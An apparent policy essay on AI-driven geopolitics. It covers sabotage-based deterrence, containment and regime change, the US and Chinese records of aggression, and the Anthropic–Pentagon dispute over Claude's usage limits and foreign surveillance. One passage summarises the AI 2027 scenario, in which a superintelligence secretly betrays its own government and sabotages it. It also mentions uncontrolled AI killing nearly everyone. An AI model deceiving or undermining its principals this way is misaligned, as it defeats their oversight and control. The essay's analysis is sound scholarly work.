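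Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose keeping the peace through the threat of attack (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks, and they would bomb data centres only if those failed. To limit the danger, states would make these steps clear in advance and build their largest data centres far from cities.

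If the plan worked, few civilians would die, and no state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. But attacking a power station that supplies a data centre may also cut power to a hospital, and the country under attack might retaliate before it knew how far the attack would go.

A rival would also find it hard to know when to strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, summarises the premise as the fear that even nuclear-armed countries couldn't resist superintelligence. But the danger comes from the size of the gap between the two countries' AI, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that there is no single threshold at which a country has superintelligence and wins. A rival may strike too early and start a war over a project that was never going to threaten it, or wait and lose the ability to strike.

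Some researchers at RAND expect sabotage anyway. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. When the model includes dangers both sides share, such as misuse and loss of control, it can also produce conditions for cooperation.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making AI infrastructure resilient so that nobody gains much by attacking it. This could mean spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower made sure enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

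Resilience makes mutual sabotage less effective. A country whose data centres can survive an attack has less to fear from its rivals, but they can no longer use sabotage to stop it from pulling ahead. Resilience therefore works best if Fearon is right that a lead in AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence. If he is wrong, it could protect the leading state until no other state could defend itself.

### When disarming a government isn't enough

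Containment can also grow into regime change. A government that doesn't want to be contained will hide weapons, mislead inspectors and look for ways around the rules. The leading state must then watch it indefinitely, and officials may start to think that replacing it with a friendlier one would be easier.

American policy towards Iraq moved from containment to invasion. The UN had tied the sanctions to disarmament, but in 1997 Albright, by then secretary of state, said the United States would not agree to lift them just because Iraq complied on weapons. This gave Saddam Hussein less reason to comply. In 1998 Congress passed a law that made removing him an aim of American policy, and in 2003 the United States invaded, largely because it believed he still had weapons that he had in fact given up. The invasion and the violence that followed killed far more than 100,000 civilians.

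*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a much gentler version of the same change. In one of its two endings, the United States slows down long enough to build a superintelligence that it can control. That AI negotiates what looks like an arms control treaty with China's superintelligence, which is secretly disloyal to the Chinese government and betrays it in the deal. Around 2030, protests break out in China, China's AI sabotages the government's attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to democratic elections. Other countries then join a world government that carries the UN's name but that the United States plainly controls.

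This is the happier ending. In the other, neither government controls its AI, which eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The scenario includes a plausible mechanism, though it isn't evidence that anything will happen and could have been written so that the treaty held. To enforce limits on a rival's AI, a leading state needs access to the computers that the rival's government depends on, and the same access could help it bring that government down. Many Chinese people might welcome the result, at least at first, but they would have had no say in whether foreign AI should choose the moment. A real coup in a country with nuclear weapons also might not be bloodless.

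A state's aims can also widen because power changes its leaders or because new leaders replace them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this the type shift problem. A president who sincerely wants only containment might want more once it became easy to get, and the next president might want more from the start.

### Promises that a rival could believe

Patell and Guest's paper is mostly about how the United States could prevent a war by convincing its adversaries that it would spare them. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under a policy of restraint, the United States would decide not to trample its adversaries even if its AI made that easy. It would benefit from this policy because a preventive war would be terrible for Americans too.

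Simply promising restraint would achieve little, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Large upfront payments wouldn't help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from being left alone until its AI is ready and would gladly pay.

A promise becomes believable if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. In the ten-period example, the leading state could gain 1.55 by breaking its word, so the rival could trust it if a larger penalty was certain. Patell and Guest reach the same rule in their model. But the real gains from domination might be enormous, and a penalty that looks ruinous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Other countries might also be too weak by then to punish it.

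Some of their proposals would need no new technology:

- American officials could hold regular talks with adversaries, which would give both sides a chance to notice if aims were changing.
- Presidents could appoint people with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty.
- AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
- Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and closer oversight of secret weapons and covert action.

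Technical and legal safeguards both have weaknesses. Developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse a given kind of request, and anyone who has a copy of the model can cheaply retrain it to comply. Laws about war may not cover AI at all. For example, a 2014 bill, which never passed, would have required consultation on combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI attack might not have met either condition, since it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours.

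The more ambitious proposals would give other countries some physical power over the United States. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or install switches that disable its own military data centres if it strikes first. But an aggressive United States might recapture the chips, fool the weapons' sensors or secretly build others without the restrictions. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of this today.

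They find a partial precedent for automatic penalties in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return if a participant complained of serious violations and the Security Council didn't vote to keep them lifted. The precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because the automatic penalty applied to Iran, the weaker party, while the United States faced nothing comparable when it abandoned the deal in 2018.

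Restraint is easier to demonstrate if the rival is unsure how powerful American AI will become. Suppose that in the ten-period example the rival thinks there is only an even chance that the new AI will leave it helpless. If the AI disappoints, it expects to keep getting 0.4 per period. Its average expectation for each later period is then 0.225, and peace is worth

1 + 9 × 0.225 = 3.025

This is slightly more than the 3 it could expect from war. When the two values are that close, a rival might need only a little reassurance to stay at peace, so even weak measures could matter. It would need even less reassurance if it expected to catch up within a few years, because the promise would only have to last until then.

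Patell and Guest write that a reputation for restraint would also help. Their paper appeared seven weeks after the United States seized Venezuela's president.

Their proposals are for adversaries that might otherwise start a war. China and Russia can threaten one, so Washington has a selfish reason to reassure them. Kenya would also benefit if American AI respected every country's sovereignty, but it can't threaten a war, so the argument from self-interest doesn't require the United States to extend the promise to it. And a promise not to threaten a country's survival would still allow the United States to impose sanctions or a ban on advanced medicines, or to leave that country's people with no way to earn a living.

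## Whether it matters which government leads

American supporters of the AI race usually expect their own government to contain rivals and the Chinese government to conquer them. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that democracies with the best AI could "contain" autocracies, but that selling chips to Beijing might help it to "conquer us militarily". Aschenbrenner, in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness*, likewise forecasts conquest by authoritarians and noninterference by the United States. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, described the Chinese Communist Party as seeking dominance in technology "at America's expense". Chinese officials instead call their own country's rise peaceful and accuse the United States of hegemony.

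People who trust their own government to treat foreigners better may be right, since the United States and China do differ. But many of these writers leave out the premise their prediction depends on, which is that the United States either has different aims toward foreigners than China does or faces constraints that China doesn't.

Swapping the countries' names quickly shows whether an argument depends on which government leads. Amodei writes that if one country's military had vastly better AI, other countries would be as helpless as mice in a war against humans. That is just as true if the military is American. He lists democracies as a danger, second only to the Chinese Communist Party, but both there and in the legal limits he proposes, he worries mainly about what they might do to their own citizens.

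Aschenbrenner has an argument for democratic leadership that wouldn't work equally well for an autocracy, which is a point in its favour. He says he supports democracy partly because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies can find and correct their mistakes. Foreigners would benefit from this if American voters learned about their government's mistakes abroad and cared enough to punish it for them. He also wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", which is hard to reconcile with noninterference.

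### Repression at home and aggression abroad

In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Nathan Robinson criticises Amodei for confusing authoritarianism with aggression. He argues that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself, and that foreigners should ask whether the country is aggressive. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

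A government can treat its own citizens very differently from foreign populations. Communist Albania was one of the most repressive countries in Europe, but it spent decades building bunkers against invasion. Victorian Britain had a parliament, a free press and independent courts, yet it ruled a quarter of the world.

Robinson thinks the United States is much more aggressive than China. He cites the seizure of Venezuela's president, the killing of suspected drug smugglers in the Caribbean, threats to take Greenland by force, and attempts to bring down the governments of Iran and Cuba. He concludes that China is more trustworthy abroad, but he doesn't examine China's wars.

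He also separates repression from aggression too sharply. A ruler who has silenced his opponents can start a war without anyone arguing against it. Police technology developed for one population works on another, and Anthropic says Chinese exports of it have helped other autocrats stifle dissent. That harms foreigners even if China never attacks anyone.

Repression can also be evidence about a government's motives. Foreigners under a leading state would have no vote and few rights, so the best guide to their treatment may be how the state treats people at home who also lack votes and rights. China has detained about a million Uyghurs. Over more than twenty years, the United States has held about 780 foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, most of them without trial. The American example involves far fewer people, but it shows that a government can respect its citizens' rights and still deny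 the same rights to foreigners.

### China's record of force abroad

Panickssery makes the most detailed case that China is not aggressive. He writes that, as far as he can tell, it has never attacked a country it doesn't border or covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. It has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. Its only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has settled most of its land borders peacefully, often taking the smaller part of the disputed territory.

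The claim about distant countries is false. In 1411 soldiers from the treasure fleet of the Ming admiral Zheng He stormed the capital of Kotte, a kingdom in Sri Lanka, and took its king to China as a captive. Chinese accounts say the king had attacked first. The emperor released him but had officials choose a replacement, so China used force to change the ruler of a kingdom thousands of kilometres away.

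The claim about covert action is also false. Under Mao, China armed and trained communist insurgents in Burma, Thailand and Malaya. It also trained fighters from Sawaba, a movement that tried to overthrow the government of Niger in 1964. Panickssery quotes Henry Kissinger's judgement that China "does not proselytize", but Mao's government tried to spread revolution on several continents. Mao's successors cut this aid sharply, and by the 1990s it had largely ended.

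Even if the claim about distant countries had been true, China's neighbours could have learned little from it. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people in what is now northern Xinjiang. Massacre, war and smallpox may have killed most of a population of around 600,000. In 1950 the new communist government sent its army into Tibet, which had governed itself for nearly four decades, though no major power formally recognised it as independent. China has ruled Tibet ever since and put down a large uprising there in 1959. This rule is domination of a foreign people if Tibetans count as one.

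Panickssery appealed to China's "entire history", which includes the Ming and Qing. A defender could reasonably object that both were monarchies with little connection to today's government, and that the Qing rulers were Manchus. But excluding the old empires for those reasons would also mean excluding their centuries of peace.

The communist government's three largest foreign wars suggest that its aims have often been limited:

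- In October 1950 it sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers into Korea as American-led forces approached the Chinese border. This was partly defensive, although Mao had approved North Korea's invasion of the South beforehand.
- In 1962 it defeated India in a month-long war over their border, then withdrew from most of the land it had taken in the east. It kept Aksai Chin, the disputed plateau in the west.
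- In 1979 it invaded Vietnam, which had overthrown China's ally in Cambodia. Tens of thousands of people probably died. The Chinese army left after about a month.

China hasn't fought a full-scale war since 1979, while the United States has fought several. That is stronger evidence for Panickssery's argument than anything in the Ming or Qing periods.

China's military budget is nearly five times France's. China spends a smaller share of its output on its military, as he notes (1.7 percent against 2.1 percent), but its economy is about six times as large. Chinese warships also use a base in Cambodia that China helped to expand. His point about border settlements applies only to land. At sea, China claims most of the South China Sea and rejected a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal in favour of the Philippines.

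Taiwan doesn't appear in this record because China hasn't invaded it. Beijing regards the island as part of China and has never renounced the use of force to take it. If it invaded, it would deny that this was foreign aggression, but 23 million people would come under a government they didn't choose.

### The United States of 1895

The United States of 1895, Panickssery's own counterexample, went to war with Spain in 1898 and took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico. It then crushed an independence movement in the Philippines in a war that killed some 200,000 Filipinos, according to the journalist Stephen Kinzer. Many died of disease and hunger.

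China's record is nearly worthless as evidence if a weak country's restraint does not predict what it will do once it is strong. But the United States of 1895 was not really a restrained country. It had taken about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s and driven Native Americans off most of their land. In 1893 its marines had landed in Honolulu while American settlers overthrew Hawaii's queen. A European who had looked at how Americans treated the people within their reach would have predicted much better what the country would do once it was strong.

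The same method gives a mixed prediction for China. It subjugated the Tibetans and Uyghurs, who were within its reach. Vietnam and northern India were also within reach, but China withdrew from all or most of the land it took there. It now has more warships than any other country and has had years to use them, but it has used them mainly to press its claims near its own coast. This is some evidence against the idea that only a weak navy held it back. However, China still faces the American navy, and nobody has seen how it behaves without a rival that can stop it.

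### The American record of regime change

In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Her count draws on the National Archives, presidential libraries and documents she got the government to declassify.

Not all of them were violent. Her cases include assassination plots, sponsored coups and aid to rebels, but also secret help for a favoured party in an ordinary election, as in Italy. Such help is much milder than arming a rebel army, so the total is a better measure of how often Washington interfered than of how much harm it did.

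*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) reports O'Rourke's finding that only 39 percent of the covert attempts replaced the government. Target countries were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in the following years, especially if the attempt failed. Washington may have picked countries that were already unstable, which would explain part of the difference. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), an essay on the website Antiwar.com, cites her finding that the United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the covert cases.

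O'Rourke also argues that Americans interfered abroad for security. They wanted to remove enemies, split hostile alliances, and keep friendly countries under leaders who would stay friendly. They acted when a government's policies persistently differed from Washington's and they could find a plausible replacement. She disputes the usual explanation, which Panickssery shares, that Americans interfere out of a missionary wish to spread their principles.

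For foreign populations, it matters which explanation is right. A missionary state would keep interfering after it had defeated its rivals. A state that wanted only security might stop, since many of the 64 attempts were moves against the Soviet Union that would make no sense without a rival. But another motive was to keep friendly countries in line, which a leading state could go on doing indefinitely. The attempts succeeded most often in weak democracies that were already American allies.

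AI might also change how often such attempts succeed. Jon Lindsay, a reviewer in the Rovner roundtable, predicted in 2021 that technology would make interference cheaper and therefore more common, but less effective, because governments facing low costs would try schemes they didn't much believe in. He was writing about tools such as online election meddling. An AI that could find every official willing to join a coup, and work out what to offer each one, might make interference both cheaper and more effective.

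No one has assembled a comparable count for China. O'Rourke could count American operations because the American government eventually releases many of its secrets, while Chinese archives from the same period are mostly closed. The American total is probably still much higher, since China was far poorer and had fewer ways to reach distant countries. But part of the contrast between the two countries' records comes from American openness, which is one reason people give for trusting the United States.

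### Elections, courts and newspapers

In the first reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Erich Grunewald expects AI development to be less transparent under the Chinese Communist Party than in the United States, so the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions. He adds that American voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits could encourage responsible decisions or stop someone from using early AGI to seize power. Another commenter answers that the top AI laboratories publish little in either country.

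Grunewald's argument is strongest for dangers that everyone shares. If an AI system escaped its developers' control in California and a newspaper reported it, Kenyans would learn about it too. An American court that stopped a president from seizing power with AI would also protect foreigners from whatever he planned to do next. But these institutions have a poorer record of protecting foreigners from a president who stays within the law at home.

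In two American cases, domestic restraints on the government worked, but only years after the harm began. In 1975 a Senate committee exposed American plots to assassinate foreign leaders, and the next year President Ford banned political assassination. In the 1980s Congress prohibited military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but Reagan administration officials secretly kept supplying them until the press and Congress uncovered the operation in 1986.

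*Rule by Secrecy* argues that US officials preferred covert action because it let them avoid public accountability. If so, accountability did constrain them somewhat, since they would otherwise have had little reason to avoid it, but it also pushed them towards methods that voters couldn't see. AI could make those methods even easier to hide by reducing the number of people who might talk to a reporter.

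China has no equivalent of the Senate committee. A Chinese journalist who exposed a plot to kill a foreign leader would probably go to prison, and no opposition party would use the story in the next election. The American restraints are slow and unreliable, but a foreigner would still prefer to have them.

### Why foreigners count for little in either system

Selectorate theory explains why even a well-functioning democracy might treat foreigners badly. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, sets out the theory. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, which requires the support of a group called the winning coalition. This group is roughly half of the voters in a democracy and may be a few thousand officials and officers in a one-party state.

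A leader who needs the support of only a few thousand people to stay in power can reward each of them with jobs, contracts and cash. A leader who needs tens of millions can't afford to, so he does better by providing things that everyone uses, such as schools, roads and safety. This is why the theory predicts that democracies will treat their citizens well. But leaders in Washington and Beijing don't need the support of Kenyans, so neither loses office by ignoring them.

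The theory does predict that autocracies and democracies would harm foreigners in different ways. An autocrat has more reason to seize land and mines, because a small group of supporters can easily divide them. A democratic leader has more use for policies that benefit voters in general, such as a foreign country's agreement to host a military base, and buying a policy often costs less than conquering a country.

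Suppose the United States wants a concession that would cost a country of 10 million voters $60 million, or $6 each. It offers the country's leader $10 million, which he can share among his supporters.

| Whose support the leader needs | Each supporter receives | Each supporter loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 officials and officers | $10,000 | $6 | He accepts |
| 5 million voters | $2 | $6 | He refuses |

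The dictator makes the deal even though it costs his people six times what the United States pays. On this view, a democratic superpower will often find foreign dictators more useful than foreign democrats, which fits O'Rourke's finding that Washington usually backed authoritarian forces. She attributes her cases to security concerns rather than American domestic politics, but the two explanations are compatible.

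Foreigners can have some influence through relatives who vote. Cuban Americans have shaped American policy towards Cuba for decades, but they have mostly used that influence to keep the embargo. Having relatives in the winning coalition therefore doesn't guarantee kinder treatment.

### Democracies and the killing of civilians

Political scientists have also tested whether democracies kill fewer foreign civilians in war. In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes (2007) examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found little support for the idea that democratic values lead governments to kill fewer civilians. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants, and they killed more in wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down. They didn't appear to have become more restrained in recent wars.

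Downes's explanation is that elected leaders are accountable to voters. A leader who is losing a long war, or losing too many soldiers in it, expects to lose office and may attack civilians to end the war sooner. Elections, which are supposed to restrain governments, would in this situation make attacks on civilians more likely.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) studied wars from the same period and found no evidence that a state's type of government explained how many civilians it deliberately killed. Signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not seem to matter either, even for democracies. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars, and wars with expansive aims.

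They suggest some reasons why their results on regime type differ from those of an earlier study by Downes. Downes recorded only whether a state had made victims of civilians, while they estimated how many civilians it had intentionally killed. A state that killed 1,000 people and one that killed 100,000 could look the same in his data but not in theirs. He also left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians, while they included every state and tried to adjust for differences in military strength. Military strength matters here because many democracies were rich and had large bomber fleets, which may be part of the reason they killed more people.

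Neither study supports the belief that foreign civilians are safer from a democracy at war than from other governments. The evidence is also too weak to conclude that they are in more danger, because the two studies disagree about that and there have been few very deadly wars. Research on how governments treat their own people mostly finds that democracies treat them better, so democracy seems to protect citizens much more than it protects foreigners.

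A leading state's aims might therefore matter more than how it chose its leaders. Disabling a rival's missiles would be a short operation with a limited aim, and states have killed fewer civilians in wars of that kind. Replacing the rival's government and then fighting the resistance would combine expansive aims with a guerrilla war.

Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies deliberately attacked civilians when they became desperate, but spared them when they won quickly against much weaker enemies, as in the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A decisive lead from superintelligence might keep a democracy from ever becoming desperate. But Downes is writing about deliberate attacks, and Iraqis still died in very large numbers after the quick victory of 2003.

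Both statistical studies cover only wars between states, so they leave out colonial wars such as the American one in the Philippines. This is a serious omission, because a state that leads in AI would be more like an industrial power fighting a people who can't resist it than like a combatant in the First World War. *Civilized Barbarism*, an article on colonial violence, explains why such wars can be so brutal. The weaker side avoids battle, so the stronger one burns crops and villages. Colonial officers often thought their enemies racially inferior, which made it easier to justify punishing whole communities. Colonial governments also left much of the repression to local intermediaries. A machine army could search for guerrillas without burning villages, and it wouldn't necessarily share an officer's prejudices, but it would still follow the policy of the government that owned it.

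### A democracy may not stay one

The comparison also assumes that the two governments will keep their present form. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) uses data on all conflicts since 1948 and finds that the start of a conflict causes a large decline in democracy. Institutions weaken at once, keep eroding for almost a decade and don't recover. Governments censor the press, purge judges and restrict civil liberties, which weakens the same restraints that Grunewald relies on.

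This decline wouldn't necessarily happen in the United States. It appeared only in certain conflicts, including civil wars, a country's first conflict, and conflicts in deeply divided societies. The United States has fought many wars and remained a democracy. But the decline also appeared in conflicts that governments won, so victory over China wouldn't by itself make American institutions safe.

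AI adds a danger that past wars did not, because a president with obedient machines could more easily ignore a court or cancel an election. Foreigners who had counted on American institutions would then face a leading state that no longer had them.

A government can also change for the better. One reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that Americans can replace their leaders every four years and could adopt a very different economic system if AI took their jobs. China has no such schedule for replacing its leaders, though its policies changed enormously after Mao died. Elections would help foreigners more if AI's effects arrived over decades than if one president made all the lasting decisions in a single term.

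### What people outside both countries might prefer

Two non-American writers who compared the powers at length both lean towards the United States, with different degrees of confidence. One, an Australian, wrote the essay that predicts fairly high average welfare under Chinese leadership, and worries that having American friends has biased this preference. The Australian's main reason for favouring the United States is that liberal societies are better at moral progress, since they have been quicker to extend concern to groups they once ignored. Taiwan has a similar cultural heritage to mainland China but a democratic government, and it does much better on this, which suggests that the problem is the political system and not Chinese culture.

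If moral concern kept expanding, it might eventually include foreigners, which would make neglect less likely. The essay cites figures showing that Americans give 1.44 percent of their country's output to charity and Chinese people 0.03 percent, but gives them little weight. Only about 5 percent of American giving, or roughly 0.07 percent of American output, goes to international causes.

Government aid is a better measure of what a state would do. American foreign aid was about a quarter of 1 percent of output in 2023. Panickssery puts it at 1.2 percent, but that appears to be its share of the federal budget. The correct figure is still higher than the 0.07 percent he gives for China. But in 2025 the Trump administration closed the main American aid agency, which showed how quickly one administration can reverse decades of policy.

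The other writer, a citizen of an American ally, argued on LessWrong in June 2026 that a Chinese victory wouldn't be much worse than an American one. The United States is the world's richest country and shares its wealth very unequally at home, so the writer sees little reason to expect it to share the wealth from AI with everyone else. The writer also imagined Washington, which has already sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court, using AI to automate sanctions on people abroad whose opinions it disliked. A commenter warned against judging the American state by its current leaders. The writer replied that American foreign policy changes less between presidents than people think, and O'Rourke's record of attempts under presidents of both parties supports that.

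How much it matters which government leads may depend mostly on where someone lives. A Taiwanese person has reason to prefer an American lead, and so does a Filipino fisherman whose waters China claims. A Cuban or Iranian who fears an American attack has reason to prefer a Chinese lead, though a dissident in either country might disagree. Kenya is far from both powers and useful to them mainly as a customer or supplier, so Kenyans are more likely to face neglect or dependence than conquest. The evidence on neglect and dependence favours the United States only slightly.

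Grunewald doubts that anyone will face the choice in this form. Because American companies are ahead, he thinks the realistic alternatives are AGI in the United States alone, or in the United States first and in China some months later. Policies such as chip controls mostly affect the length of that delay. For people in other countries, a longer delay would mean more time in which no rival could check Washington. A shorter one would give them a second supplier sooner but also increase the risk of war between the United States and China.

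## How governments treat foreigners with the AI they have now

Governments already use AI on people abroad. Their conduct is weak evidence of how a state that led in advanced AI would behave, because no government yet has AI that makes it too powerful to resist. But it is more direct evidence than the record of the Ming dynasty or of the United States in 1895, because today's institutions are deciding how to use an early form of the same technology on foreigners.

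### Anthropic's two limits

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic prohibited the department from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

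On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out new contract language that would allow "all lawful use". *Anthropic and the DoW* collects the reasons officials gave. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, argued that the military couldn't trust a system that a private company could switch off. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

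Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two limits had not held up the military's use of Claude. Officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

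Hegseth announced the label on 27 February. Hours later, Duffy writes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. OpenAI soon announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Duffy points out that OpenAI can enforce those terms only by walking away, which Anthropic had also thought it was free to do.

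### The lawsuits

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) argued that Congress wrote the statute at issue in the Washington case to stop sabotage by hostile actors, and that Hegseth was using it to punish an American company for its opinions.

The courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the unresolved contract dispute and Claude's restrictions could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge,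 Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court probably will, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

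The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, which had analysed intelligence in a system called Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, technology chief of the military software company Palantir, said the change had no operational impact. In June a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

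A company can refuse to sell its AI for a purpose it objects to, but the government can then buy from a competitor. A refusal would protect foreigners only if every other company with good enough AI also refused.

The dispute is nevertheless some evidence that American institutions can check the government, because a company challenged the defence secretary during a war and won in one court. But the judges were ruling on the company's rights. When the Washington court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison did not include harm to people abroad.

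### Who the limits protected

The surveillance limit protected only Americans. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". In its complaint, the company described the forbidden use as "surveillance of Americans en masse" (quoted in Wittes, 2026, *The Situation*). Parnell's assurance was also about Americans, and OpenAI's limit applied to domestic surveillance. Despite their hostility, the companies and the Pentagon did not publicly disagree about spying on foreigners.

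The limit on fully autonomous weapons would protect foreigners too, since the American military would mostly use such weapons against them. But Amodei objected only that current AI is too unreliable, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. Wittes thinks the dispute over surveillance is real, but he doubts that the military has any fully autonomous weapons it wants to run on Claude, so the dispute over weapons may be hypothetical for now.

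Several non-American readers of the statement were dismayed. One asked whether Anthropic believed that mass surveillance of non-Americans was "just fine". Another pointed to Amodei's promise not to supply a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk" and read it as meaning only American civilians, though the phrase could cover civilians anywhere.

A defender of the distinction replied that a government has far more power over its own citizens than over foreigners. The defender argued that over the past few decades, the average non-American's own government had affected their life much more than American wars, drone strikes or the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib had. People may stop speaking freely or organising if they fear their own police, but they are less likely to do so because a foreign agency reads their email. Another reader added that citizens are supposed to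 control their government through politics, and that a government can prevent this by spying on its opponents.

Critics answered that foreign surveillance can harm people when the foreign state passes what it collects to their own government. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people in a purge of communists. During the killings the American embassy gave the army lists of Communist Party members. The diplomat who had compiled the lists later told a reporter that they had been a big help to the army.

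Defenders of US surveillance are probably right that it has done the average foreigner little harm so far. But their argument depends on the United States having limited power in other countries, and a decisive lead in AI would remove that limit. Anyone who expects a leading state to be able to overrule every other government therefore can't use this argument to show that its surveillance would be harmless.

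### What American law allows

American law makes the same distinction Anthropic did. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, applies the distinction to electronic messages. It works in three steps:

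1. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask a special court to approve the categories of intelligence they want and the rules for collecting it.
2. Intelligence analysts choose targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States.
3. American communications companies hand over the targets' messages.

No judge approves the individual targets, and the government doesn't have to suspect them of a crime. It only has to expect to collect foreign intelligence, which can include information relevant to American foreign policy, so a Kenyan trade negotiator's email could qualify.

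The government reported about 292,000 targets in 2024. Wittes calls the programme vast, but says it is not technically mass surveillance because analysts choose each target. American agencies can also collect foreigners' communications under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order doesn't require them to get a court's approval.

AI would let agencies use much more of what they collect. If each of the 292,000 targets sent or received 50 messages a day, and an analyst could read 500 a day, reading everything would take 29,200 analysts, so agencies would have to leave most messages unread. An AI that could translate and summarise every message would remove this accidental protection without any change in the law.

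In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 only until April 2026. Even if the section lapsed, collection could continue until the court's existing approvals ran out, and Executive Order 12333 has no expiry date. The 2024 debate was mostly about Americans whose messages the government had collected because they communicated with foreign targets. One proposal, which failed in the House on a 212 to 212 vote, would have required a warrant to search for those Americans' messages but not to read the messages of foreigners abroad.

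Foreigners have some protection from US surveillance. In 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to keep their surveillance necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality. He also created a court to review complaints from approved countries, mainly European ones. But these protections depend on an executive order, which a later president can revoke without Congress's approval.

The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" therefore means something different for foreigners. Even Americans have few legal protections against AI surveillance, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, partly because the government can buy data about their movements and web browsing without a warrant. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department's own policies on AI and autonomous weapons are sufficient. Although those policies may restrain soldiers, the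 department can rewrite them.

### AI and the bombing of Gaza

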